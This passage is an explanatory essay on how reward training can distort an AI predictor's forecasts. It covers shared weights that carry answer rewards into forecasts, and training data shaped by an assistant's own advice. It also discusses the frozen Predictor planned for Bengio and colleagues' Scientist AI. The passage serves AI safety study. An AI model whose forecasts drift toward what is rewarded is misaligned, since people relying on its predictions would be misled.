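Separate outputs can still influence each other if they come from the same network. Suppose a network forecasts the log-odds of an on-time departure as $z$ but uses $z + c$ when it answers a passenger, where $c$ is meant to capture the effect of reward. At first, $z$ is −0.85, a 30% chance, and $c$ is zero. Training on reward then raises the answer's log-odds by 2. Because $z$ and $c$ affect the answer equally, gradient training at equal learning rates raises each by 1. The answer rises to 76%, as intended, but the forecast also rises to 54%, even though only the answer was rewarded.

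Freezing $z$ would prevent this, but then the same training could no longer improve the network's forecasts. Another option is to give the forecast its own training signal, which is how Zhang, Makhija and colleagues kept their models from getting worse at predicting terminal output.

If the planned Scientist AI agent only queries a frozen Predictor, its goals can't change the Predictor's weights. But Bengio also spoke of training the Predictor "in a modified way" to make an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that if the Predictor learns from the consequences of its own actions, this brings back the pressure they want to avoid.

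Goals can also affect a completely separate predictor through its data. Suppose 90% of 7 a.m. flights leave on time, so an assistant recommends them to everyone. The flights fill up, boarding takes longer, and only 75% now leave on time. A predictor trained on last year's records still predicts 90%. Developers can retrain it on newer records, but those depend partly on the assistant's advice. A similar problem arises if tuned assistants write much of the training text for base models.

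Bengio and colleagues allow the records used in a later training run to include the consequences of published forecasts. In the crew example, if the airline had always published 20%, those records would show 20% of flights leaving on time, but would contain no direct evidence of what happens after a forecast of 70%. The Predictor would have to infer that from similar cases, and Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small examples of forecasts that affect their own outcomes. They also assume that the same causes operate in the future as in the past. If the small examples don't resemble the airline's decisions closely enough, someone would have to publish a 70% forecast to find out what happens, at the risk of misleading passengers.
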